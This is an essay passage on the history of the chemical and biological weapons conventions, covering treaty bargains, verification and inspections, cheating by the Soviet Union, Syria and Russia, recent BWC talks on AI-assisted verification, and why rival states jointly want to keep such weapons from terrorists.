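Both superpowers now wanted a treaty, but the United States was also making new chemical weapons. It had stopped production in 1969, and in 1985 Congress funded a new type, binary weapons, which keep two less toxic ingredients apart until the shell or bomb is on its way to the target. Supporters said the old stocks were deteriorating, the country needed a credible way to retaliate, and the programme would push Moscow to accept inspection. The United States began assembling the first shells in December 1987, months after Moscow had accepted inspection.

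The treaty would give countries ten years to destroy their chemical weapons, and France worried that those with small stocks might run out long before the superpowers did. In 1987 France proposed letting every party keep, or even build, a "security stockpile" of one or two thousand tons until the last two years of that period. Nearly every other delegation objected that this would encourage countries to acquire chemical weapons just before a ban, and France withdrew the idea in 1988.

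The United States hedged in a similar way. In September 1989 President George H. W. Bush told the UN that his country would destroy 98 per cent of its stocks within eight years of a treaty taking effect, provided the Soviet Union joined. It would destroy the rest only if every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined too. He also proposed that the superpowers cut their stocks by more than 80 per cent before any treaty. Bernauer points out that this offered little new, because Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the older weapons. In the same month, the administration reportedly decided to seek permission to go on making binary weapons after the treaty took effect. That December Bush reportedly offered to drop this demand if Moscow accepted his September plan.

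The result was a bilateral agreement at the Washington summit of June 1990. The two sides had already settled on equal low levels in February, according to the State Department's *Press Fact Sheets for the Summit* (1990). Under the agreement, both would stop production when it took effect, without waiting for a global ban (White House, 1990). They would destroy at least half their declared stocks by the end of 1999 and get down to 5,000 tons each by 2002, with inspectors watching. Each side could still hedge against countries staying out of a global convention. Once the convention was in force, each would go down to 500 tons within eight years, and a conference would then decide whether enough countries had joined to justify going to zero. Other countries would have had to give up the weapons completely while the two largest possessors kept some and waited to see who joined.

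Bush abandoned this position on 13 May 1991, less than three months after the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait while facing the threat of Iraqi gas attacks. In his *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (Bush, 1991), he said that the war had "once again raised the specter of chemical weapons" and promised that once the convention was in force, the United States would not use them for any reason, even retaliation. He also committed the country unconditionally to destroying all its stocks within ten years.

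SIPRI also credits the threat of gas in the Gulf War with helping the negotiators finish. They completed the text on 7 August 1992, according to the *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). Governments began signing it in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 had signed within two days.

### The bargains inside the treaty

The chemical industry's trade associations helped to design the convention, which companies could probably have blocked in several parliaments. In October 1987 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made about 90 per cent of American chemicals, announced its support. It asked for protection of commercial secrets and opposed any expansion of the planned inspections, since it thought no routine system could be foolproof. European and Japanese associations took similar positions. They advised the negotiators on what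 companies should report and how inspectors should behave on site. Many governments also tested the draft procedures in their own chemical plants and brought the results to Geneva. At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, the world's chemical industry jointly backed a ban for the first time.

Bernauer writes that supporting the treaty was a hard choice for the companies, because inspections would cost them money and might reveal valuable secrets. The draft treaty had lighter requirements for plants whose chemicals posed less risk, which reduced some of the cost. The negotiators also added an annex on confidential information in 1989.

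Challenge inspections were harder to reconcile with secrecy, because a government could demand one anywhere. Western countries worried most about commercial secrets. Argentina, Brazil, India, Yugoslavia and China worried that a rival might demand an inspection to embarrass them or gather intelligence. Negotiators settled on managed access, which drew more on the British compromise than on the American draft. The inspected state cannot refuse a challenge inspection, but it can negotiate what the inspectors see. It may cover equipment, put away papers, or limit inspectors to some rooms that they choose at random. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. Managed access made challenge inspections acceptable to governments with legitimate secrets, though it may also help governments conceal violations.

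Other bargains gave countries reasons to join. In May 1991, Bush had proposed that members should refuse to trade in weapons-related materials with countries that stayed out, and the treaty includes a graduated version of this. As SIPRI explains, members can transfer the most dangerous chemicals only to one another. Three years after the treaty took effect, the same rule would apply to a second group of chemicals with more commercial uses. For a third group, which industry uses in large quantities, a buyer outside the treaty must certify what the chemicals are for. A country with a sizeable chemical industry would therefore lose trade by staying out.

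Countries that gave up chemical retaliation also wanted some protection in return. The treaty allows them masks, detectors and other defences, and any member facing a chemical attack or threat can ask the others for help through the OPCW. Good defences also reduce what an attacker can gain from gas. The treaty also promised developing countries freer trade and cooperation in peaceful chemistry. Wasil and colleagues see this as an incentive to join, and suggest that an agreement on AI could share useful applications for the same purpose.

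### The Australia Group

The promise of freer trade conflicted with the exporting countries' existing export controls. Western governments had begun to control exports of ingredients and equipment when it became clear that their companies had supplied Iraq's chemical programme. In 1985 they started to coordinate these controls through the Australia Group, an informal club that usually met in the Australian embassy in Paris. By 1989 its 20 member countries all controlled the export of nine chemicals and warned their companies about more than 40 others. Soviet-bloc countries also had export controls and coordinated them to a limited extent.

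Many developing countries called these controls discriminatory. The members decided what everyone else could buy, and the restricted chemicals were also used to make pesticides. Some of the countries behind the restrictions still had chemical arsenals. Critics compared this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five powers keep weapons that it forbids to others. They also feared that if exporters could stop the weapons from spreading through export controls, they would lose interest in a treaty that bound them too. In August 1989 the neutral and non-aligned countries in the Geneva talks warned that they opposed any restriction that might hamper their chemical industries or the transfer of peaceful technology.

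The exporters tightened their controls further after the Gulf War. The White House (1991) announced wider American controls that March. In May the group's members agreed to control all 50 ingredients on their list by December, according to a government report held by the American Presidency Project.

Governments still disagreed about export controls after the convention was signed. Developing countries said that the convention obliged members to remove barriers to legitimate trade, so the Australia Group should dissolve once the treaty took effect. The group's members replied that the convention also forbade them to help anyone acquire chemical weapons, and that their controls supported this duty. Both arguments have a basis in the treaty. SIPRI notes that governments had at first seen the controls as temporary, but the group had grown to 30 states by 1997 and did not disband.

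The members of the Australia Group agree to restrict exports that could help other countries make chemical weapons. The countries facing these restrictions objected to a list drawn up by their suppliers, but they were more willing to accept limits under a treaty that also bound the United States and Russia. The export controls also did not always work, and Libya built a large chemical weapons plant at Rabta with help from West European companies despite them.

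### The Senate vote

Ratification was slow. Only Fiji, Mauritius, the Seychelles and Sweden had ratified by the end of 1993, according to a later SIPRI survey. By mid-April 1997 the number had reached 74, enough for the treaty to take effect on 29 April, but neither the United States nor Russia had ratified.

The penalties Bush had proposed for countries outside the treaty now threatened American companies. The United States would also have no vote in the new organisation, and no Americans could serve as inspectors. One senator argued in the Congressional Record that without the treaty, Syria, Libya, Iran, Iraq and North Korea would have "free rein" to pursue chemical weapons.

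Opponents saw the treaty as a threat to American security. The day before the vote, the conservative Heritage Foundation published *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), which claimed that momentum had shifted against ratification. An earlier paper, *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms*, had urged Bush to keep a small chemical arsenal, arguing that the threat of retaliation was the best way to prevent an attack.

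The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997) shows that all 45 Democrats voted for it, while Republicans split 29 to 26. Nearly half of the Republican senators voted no even though a Republican president had signed the treaty and chemical manufacturers supported it. The resolution contained 28 conditions, according to President Clinton's *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

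### Why did governments agree?

One explanation is that chemical weapons had lost much of their military value, as biological weapons supposedly had by 1969. Troops could protect themselves against gas, and the American stocks were old and dangerous to store. Several NATO allies refused to host the weapons, and the United States had promised to remove its stocks from West Germany by 1992. A US government editorial on VOA later called the whole stockpile "obsolete".

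The idea that chemical weapons were losing their value does not fit the sequence of events very well. Congress was paying for new chemical weapons from 1985, France considered building its own in 1986 and 1987, and in 1989 American officials still wanted to continue production under the treaty. Meanwhile, Iraq was using gas to stop Iranian offensives.

Still, the same weapon can be worth much less to a strong country than to a weak one. Holmes recalls that American officials called gas the poor man's weapon of mass destruction. After the Gulf War, the United States had less reason than ever to think it needed gas, and plenty of reason to keep it away from governments like Iraq's. This reasoning is close to Meselson's argument about cheap biological weapons, and it would explain why Bush stopped insisting on keeping a few hundred tons. But this is an inference from the timing, since Bush did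 not call the weapons useless in his statement.

The end of the Cold War fits the dates better. The talks were stuck on inspection until Soviet policy changed, and Bernauer attributes that change mainly to developments inside the Soviet bloc. Walker, a former British arms control official, writes in the short history *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* (2022) that the end of the Cold War "facilitated in part" the agreement. But it did not lead governments to ban nuclear weapons or add inspectors to the biological convention, so it cannot explain why they banned chemical weapons in particular. It also did not remove all the obstacles, since France, the non-aligned states and the United States itself raised new ones after Moscow had given way on inspection.

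The timing of the negotiations affects what the convention shows about agreement between bitter rivals. The Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections in 1987, when the two blocs still had large armies facing each other in Europe. This was a real concession to a rival, made by a leadership that was already changing course. The Soviet Union had ceased to exist by the time governments signed the treaty in 1993.

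The political scientist Richard Price has argued that neither military uselessness nor exceptional cruelty fully explains the prohibition of chemical weapons. He argues that a moral taboo against gas developed through a series of historical accidents, and governments came to treat its use as uncivilised. *Genesis and Historical Development*, by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, gives a simpler explanation, that people have always found these weapons especially abhorrent. Price gives more weight to events such as the Hague Declaration of 1899, which banned shells designed to spread poison gas at a time when armies had made little use of them. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders and claimed that it had not broken the ban because it had fired no shells.

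Signs of the taboo also appear in the 1980s. Governments seldom lie about weapons they consider ordinary, but Iraq repeatedly denied using gas, and the Soviet Union would not admit to having any until 1987. Shevardnadze also appealed to shame when he argued with his own officials.

But the taboo was at least sixty years old by then, and it had coexisted with enormous stockpiles. It did not stop Iraq from using gas, and the Security Council took several years to act. Because the taboo had existed for so long, it cannot explain why agreement came in 1992. It may explain why governments were willing to consider a total ban on gas when they planned none for artillery or bombers. If so, the precedent is less useful for AI, because most militaries and companies that want advanced AI are openly proud of it.

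### Destroying the stockpiles

The convention gave its members ten years to destroy their chemical weapons, with at most five more in exceptional cases, so the final deadline was 2012. In 1997 Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States more than 30,000.

Neither country was ready to destroy its chemical weapons. The Soviet Union finished a destruction plant near Chapayevsk in 1989, but people living nearby objected and it became a training centre. By 1997 Russia still had no comprehensive law on destruction, and it said it would need foreign money for at least a third of the cost, which was several billion dollars. The United States helped to pay for a pilot plant at Shchuchye, and Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden also gave assistance. In 1988 the Pentagon had expected to finish the American programme by 1997 for $2.7 billion, but by 1997 the estimate for the main stockpile was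 $12.4 billion and the deadline was 2004. Some people also opposed the Army's plan to burn the agents.

The United States was the last country with a declared stockpile of chemical weapons. It destroyed the final munition on 7 July 2023 at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky, eleven years after the latest date the treaty had allowed. OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed under its supervision at 72,304.34 tonnes, which includes only the weapons that governments chose to declare.

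## Cheating and inspection since the conventions were signed

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and began greatly expanding its biological weapons programme about a year later. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines, did much of the new work. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people and that the whole programme, including the army's laboratories, employed about 60,000. He had run a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that he said could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in one wartime production run. Some specialists distrust his larger claims, but the plant was certainly very large. After the Soviet collapse, American-funded teams dismantled ten 20,000-litre fermentors there.

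Soviet leaders probably had other reasons for the programme besides suspicion that Nixon's renunciation was a hoax. Veterans of the programme say the leaders were also influenced by Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, who told them in the early 1970s that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapon. Soviet molecular biology had fallen badly behind, and military money was a way to catch up. If the veterans are right, more American openness might not have stopped the programme, because some of its backers wanted it for other reasons.

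### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. People began dying within days, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980 and did not believe the answer, but it never filed a complaint with the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

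Some outside experts thought the meat story plausible, including Meselson, who had argued for abolishing the American programme. He could not test it properly until 1992, when Russia let him bring a team to the city. The team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip on 2 April, running about four kilometres from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away, and the wind had blown in that direction that day. In *Science* in 1994, Meselson and his colleagues counted at least 66 deaths, while Alibek gives 105. The team estimated that the laboratory might have released less than a gram of spores.

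For thirteen years, foreign governments could not prove what had killed dozens of people in a major city. Researchers settled the question fairly quickly once they could interview families and visit graves.

### Defectors and visits

Most of what outsiders learned about the wider programme came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 he let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied doing any weapons work and kept them away from some of the equipment. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, an employee let slip that staff were working on smallpox.

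Soviet experts made a return visit to the United States that December. One of them, Alibek, had expected to find a secret weapons programme, but what he saw at Fort Detrick and other former weapons sites convinced him that the Americans had ended their weapons work. He defected the following year. His change of mind suggests that inspections can reassure an honest sceptic, though this one came nearly twenty years too late to affect the decision to build Biopreparat.

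Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. As president of Russia, he told Bush about the programme early in 1992, banned it in April, and in May told a newspaper that military work had caused the deaths. In September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's civilian biological sites and then their military ones. The civilian visits took place in 1993 and 1994. The Russians asked to see, among other places, the old anthrax bomb plant near Terre Haute, which by then belonged to the drug company Pfizer. But the three governments could not agree on terms for the military visits, and the process gradually ended in the mid-1990s.

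Foreign inspectors have still not seen inside the Russian army's main biological laboratories. The US State Department has concluded in its recent annual reports on arms control compliance that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Russia may have kept those laboratories closed to hide something illegal, but governments that are keeping an agreement also turn inspectors away. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) offers an explanation.

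Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should usually be able to find an agreement that leaves both better off. To trust such an agreement, each side has to see enough of the other's activities to notice cheating in time to respond. But inspectors with that much access may also learn where the other side keeps its forces and how to attack them. If catching cheating requires more access than a government can safely allow, the rivals will not reach an agreement, even if both want one and neither plans to cheat.

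One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, partly because it feared that the United States would use their findings to attack the regime. The fear was reasonable, since American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop, and when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, the targets included Saddam Hussein's security services. Coe and Vaynman also apply the idea to the great powers between the world wars and to the Cold War. They estimate that the three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

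The BWC avoided this problem because it had no inspectors. Governments tried to add them in the 1990s, after the Soviet revelations and the discovery that Iraq had also been making biological weapons. Diplomats in Geneva began negotiating a supplementary treaty, called a protocol, in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 their chairman had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. The text would have required members to declare their main biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would have made short visits to declared sites chosen at random, and a council of members could have sent them to investigate a suspicious site or outbreak.

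The United States rejected the text on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the conference that the protocol would do little to catch or deter cheats and would put national security and commercial secrets at risk. If Coe and Vaynman are right, inspections can be both too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive. A brief visit to a declared vaccine plant could reveal a company's production methods, or which diseases the army could not yet protect its soldiers against, without revealing whether the plant's owner meant to make weapons.

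Inspections also threatened to expose secret American projects that raised questions about whether the United States itself was complying. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do it unnoticed. The Pentagon also planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials said all of this was defensive and therefore legal, but other governments might have disagreed, because the general purpose criterion makes legality depend on intent.

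The trade-off is probably not the whole explanation. The Bush administration disliked several other treaties too, and Washington's European allies had similar companies and biodefence secrets but were prepared to accept the protocol. They may have had fewer secrets to protect, or cared less about how well the inspections would work. Still, nobody has since proposed a form of inspection that answers both American complaints. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification of the BWC may be impossible because biotechnology is dual-use.

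### Inspection under the chemical convention

The trade-off is milder for chemical weapons. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and making it takes particular ingredients that companies can declare and inspectors can test for. Each member of the CWC declares any chemical weapons it holds, any factories that made them, and the civilian plants that handle chemicals of concern. Inspectors then check whether the declarations match what they find. They give two to five days' notice before inspecting most civilian plants.

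The OPCW planned 200 of these industry inspections for 2025, six of them with chemical sampling. It cut back during the Covid pandemic and plans to return to its normal target of 241 in 2027, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Some 5,000 plants worldwide are open to inspection, so inspectors reach only about one in twenty each year, though they visit the riskier ones more often. The organisation is also short of money, having spent its entire cash reserve by October 2025 because members paid their dues late.

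Routine inspections cover only what governments declare. For everything else, the treaty lets any member request a challenge inspection by naming a site and explaining its suspicion. Shevardnadze had surprised the Americans by accepting this right. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has twelve hours to block the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority. If it doesn't, the accused government must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and give them some access within 108 hours.

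No government appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States has accused several members of violations in its annual reports, but has not used its right to have them inspected. One likely reason is that the accuser must name a place, which may expose a spy or an intercepted message. The accused government then has more than four days to remove evidence, and can use managed access to limit what inspectors see. If they find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused has something close to official proof of innocence. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. A first request also becomes a more serious accusation with each year that passes without one.

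The United States also weakened the system through its own law. American negotiators had spent years demanding inspections that nobody could refuse, but the 1998 act implementing the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The act also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad.

Members have used gentler procedures instead. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked Sudan to clarify allegations that it had used chemical weapons in its civil war. The governments then discussed the matter under the Executive Council's supervision. The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, told members that he had no authority to open a case himself and had not received a sufficiently substantiated request to do more.

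### Syria

Syria is the clearest case of a government lying to inspectors. It joined the CWC in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States and Russia arranged the removal of Syria's declared stockpile, and the OPCW verified the destruction of those chemicals and of 27 declared production facilities.

Syria's declaration was false. OPCW staff began finding gaps in it in 2014 and eventually listed 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of chemical agent. Attacks also continued. Syrian government forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and chlorine killed dozens of people in Douma a year later. The OPCW set up a team in 2018 to identify the perpetrators, after Russia vetoed an extension of an earlier joint investigation with the UN. In its fifth report, published in January 2026, the team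 found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on caves at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

Inspectors could tell that Syria's declaration was false but could not find what was missing. The convention's members were also slow to respond. They suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, more than seven years after it joined, a penalty they had never imposed before. The United States bombed Syrian targets after the chemical attacks at Khan Shaykhun and Douma, but neither the bombing nor the suspension produced an honest declaration.

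The hidden weapons started to appear only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited inspectors in. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that the inspectors had information about more than 100 possible sites beyond the 26 that Assad had declared. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026).

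Even a friendly government can lose evidence. In August 2025 weapons experts from the Assad era told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the authorities to leave them in place. When inspectors reached the base in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that inspectors visited the scrapyard and saw pieces that may have come from the cylinders.

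Syria corrected its declaration on 15 June 2026, and on 9 July the Executive Council restored its rights by consensus. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, points out that Syria had not settled every outstanding issue first, which members had made a condition in 2021. Members seem to have decided that a cooperative government deserved some credit before it had finished. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad had hidden, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). On 23 November a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to the state news agency's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect the declaration ever to be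 completely accurate. He attributed this partly to Israeli air strikes on chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall.

### Poisonings and tear gas

Russia is a much more powerful member than Syria, and the OPCW has had less success in holding it to account. In September 2017 the organisation confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of its declared chemical weapons. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret from the 1970s and that Russia had never declared. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess died that July after spraying herself with the agent from a discarded perfume bottle in nearby Amesbury. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack. Russia denies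 any involvement.

Novichoks were not on the CWC's schedules in 2018, so no company or government had to report them to inspectors. Poisoning someone with one was still illegal, because the general purpose criterion covers every toxic chemical. In 2019 the members, including Russia, agreed to add them to the most restricted list, its first expansion. Still, in August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia, and OPCW laboratories found a Novichok in samples taken from him.

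Navalny recovered, but he died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The OPCW describes it as more toxic than the nerve agent VX. Chemists have been able to make it since the 1990s, when companies hoped to turn it into a painkiller. Arias replied to the five governments that the convention covers such a poisoning whether the toxin comes from a frog or a laboratory.

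A government can assassinate someone with a few grams of poison. The convention's inspectors were looking for arsenals, and no system based on counting factories and tonnes could reliably find so little. The Salisbury poisoning proves that somebody had kept or made a small amount of a military nerve agent, but we can't infer from it whether Russia has a stockpile that would matter in a war.

Chemicals have been used on the battlefield in Ukraine. OPCW experts made three visits to help Ukraine between 2024 and 2025, and each time two independent laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in grenades and soil that Ukrainian investigators had collected near the front. The convention lets police use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. Soldiers who leave a trench to escape the gas become easy targets, and Nixon's officials had valued tear gas for much the same use in Vietnam. The United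 States determined in 2024 that Russia had also used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and Dutch and German intelligence reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Russia denies this and has made its own accusations against Ukraine.

The OPCW has not said who used the tear gas. Ukraine asked its experts only to identify the chemicals, and the team that names perpetrators has a mandate only for Syria. Members could extend that mandate, but Arias told them in March 2026 that they would have to decide case by case. Members must declare which riot control agents they hold, but inspectors do not check the stocks. The OPCW says it therefore cannot verify that governments use these agents only for policing.

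### The biological talks since 2025

The BWC still has only its complaints procedure. Russia is the only government that has used it to take a complaint to the Security Council. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, and only Russia and China voted for an investigation. Fluegel describes the allegations as disinformation.

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was surprising because the United States had avoided the subject of verification since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel thought that even a vague proposal was an opportunity, because the BWC seldom gets a president's attention, and he urged diplomats to look for uses of AI that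 the administration would want to promote.

Very little came of the proposal. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, recounts the meetings in Geneva that December. The United States did not submit a paper on it, but held a lunchtime event where Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The annual meeting of the treaty's members lasted a single day because Russia, which had praised Trump's idea, blocked the agenda.

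AI could help analysts sort evidence, since satellite images, scientific papers and trade records already give them more than they can read. But the main difficulty in 2001 was access. Software cannot assess what happens in a military laboratory unless the government that owns the laboratory supplies the data, and that government has the same reasons as before to withhold it. A system that reported only a yes or no to the other side might reveal less than a human inspector would, but both governments would have to trust the software and its data. The American officials in Geneva avoided a question about how to ensure that.

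Negotiations have continued in a Working Group that members created in 2022 to strengthen the convention. Its draft report included the idea of another group to develop measures, possibly legally binding, for checking compliance. The Working Group failed to finish its work in December 2025 and scheduled three more weeks of talks for 2026. By the end of the August session, it had made progress on a body to advise members on science, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Governments were still far apart on export controls, which developing and exporting countries had already argued about in the chemical weapons talks.

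The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to complete recommendations for a review conference in 2027. Guterres told the delegates in a message that the convention also lacks a permanent body to assess new science and a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, The Brussels Times reports. Even complete success that week would have produced only recommendations, and governments would still have had to negotiate any system of inspection.

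### What a ban is worth when a major party cheats

The history of biological weapons use gives little support to Guterres's claim that the BWC has helped to prevent a catastrophe for more than fifty years. The last large biological attacks by a state that historians have confirmed were Japan's in China during the Second World War. Governments had already gone more than 25 years without another before the convention existed, probably for the reasons Nixon's staff gave.

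The number of biological weapons programmes did not fall at first. CIA director William Webster told senators in 1989 that at least ten countries were working on biological weapons. Iraq had signed the convention, and South Africa was a full party when it started a secret programme in the 1980s. Today the State Department says that two countries, Russia and North Korea, have offensive programmes, and it raises questions about China and Iran. Both counts are intelligence judgements, made in different ways, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. Where programmes clearly ended, the immediate causes were a war followed by forceful UN inspections in Iraq, and political change in South Africa and Russia.

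The CWC has achieved more. Eight countries declared stockpiles, and inspectors have watched the destruction of every declared stockpile. Japan is still digging up and destroying the chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China, with OPCW inspectors present. By October 2025, workers had recovered 170,762 items and the inspectors had verified the destruction of 133,659. China and Japan have continued this work even when relations between them were very bad. Of the ten to twenty other countries that allegedly had chemical weapons in the 1980s, only a handful remain under serious suspicion.

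Chemical weapons have still been used, but on a smaller scale. Iraqi gas injured tens of thousands of Iranians in the 1980s. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, counted 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian war up to 2019 and attributed about 98 per cent of them to Assad's forces. The deadliest, at Ghouta, came before Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria's declaration of its stockpile was dishonest, but it still led to the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. After Syria gave up most of its nerve agent, its forces relied mainly on chlorine, which is far less lethal.

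The Soviet case is the hardest test, because a superpower cheated for years without being caught. The ban still limited the Soviet Union's gain in one respect, because a government cannot deter or threaten anyone with weapons it denies having. Biopreparat gave it only a hidden option for use in a war. When Pasechnik revealed the programme, the ban also gave Thatcher and Bush grounds to demand that it stop. Without the convention the programme would have been legal, and they could only have complained or started similar programmes of their own.

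On the other hand, the convention may have made the programme more attractive by removing the Soviet Union's main competitor. It also did not give the Americans the knowledge they needed to prepare. If war had come in the 1980s, they would have faced engineered strains of plague and anthrax that they had little idea existed.

The United States could survive being deceived about Biopreparat for so long because the program did nothing to weaken the American nuclear arsenal. If the hidden weapons had been able to disarm the country or win a war outright, it might not have survived the deception.

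## Why rivals both want to keep these weapons from terrorists

The nuclear arsenal that helped the United States survive years of Soviet cheating would be of little use against a terrorist group. A government's rivals can threaten its cities, its army and its survival. At a 2002 US Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 107-481*), a speaker recalled that President George H. W. Bush had warned Saddam Hussein in 1991 to expect any kind of response if Iraq used chemical weapons on American troops. Iraq did not use them, but the speaker doubted that such a threat would work on a group like al Qaeda, whose members were willing to die to kill as many people as possible.

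Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this difference that great powers can use threats to influence their rivals' intentions, but have to limit what terrorists are able to do because terrorists are less predictable.

Terrorists may also attack any state, including both sides of a rivalry. Jihadist groups have attacked American and Russian cities, and China blamed separatists from Xinjiang for a knife attack that killed 31 people in Kunming in 2014. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow, even though it was arming Ukraine against Russia. President Putin dismissed the public warnings as blackmail. Days later, gunmen from a branch of Islamic State killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city.

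Governments also share an interest in protecting their own authority. Since Max Weber, political theorists have defined the state partly by its monopoly on legitimate force within its territory. That monopoly would mean little if a private group could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Such a group could blackmail a democracy or a dictatorship. This may worry Beijing more than Washington, since the Chinese Communist Party does not tolerate organised rivals.

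### Would a government arm terrorists?

The most obvious exception would be a government that used terrorists to attack its rival. Many governments have given rifles and rockets to armed groups abroad. A witness in the US Congress' *1996 Congressional Hearings* (1996) warned that as more countries acquired weapons of mass destruction, one of them might choose to pass some on. If governments expected to gain from this, they would be tempted to cheat on a denial agreement, much as they are tempted to cheat on a restraint agreement.

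The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that giving terrorists a nuclear weapon would be as dangerous for a government as using it directly. A leader would use terrorists only if he feared retaliation and expected to stay anonymous, because without that fear he could launch the weapon himself. Lieber and Press therefore looked at how often investigators find out who was behind an attack.

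Investigators identified the attackers in only 40 to 45 per cent of more than 18,000 terrorist attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to a review by Leah (2013) in *Article Review 25*. They did much better when more people died. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) gives the rates as 40 per cent for attacks that killed up to four people and 73 per cent for those that killed more than 100. Lieber and Press (2013) report in *The Sham of All Fears* that investigators identified the attackers in 36 of the 37 attacks (97 per cent) that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major ally.

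Investigators would then have to identify the group's sponsor. Lieber and Press think this would be easy, for reasons summarized in the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*. Most terrorist groups have only one or two sponsors. A government would trust such a mission only to a group it had worked with for years, and its rivals would know about that relationship. Of the countries that sponsor terrorism, Lieber and Press count only Pakistan as having nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

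The evidence for this second step is weaker. The 97 per cent figure describes how often investigators found the group, and it comes from only 37 attacks. To identify the sponsor, Lieber and Press rely on the list of suspects being short. That seems reasonable for nuclear weapons, as long as the list stays short.

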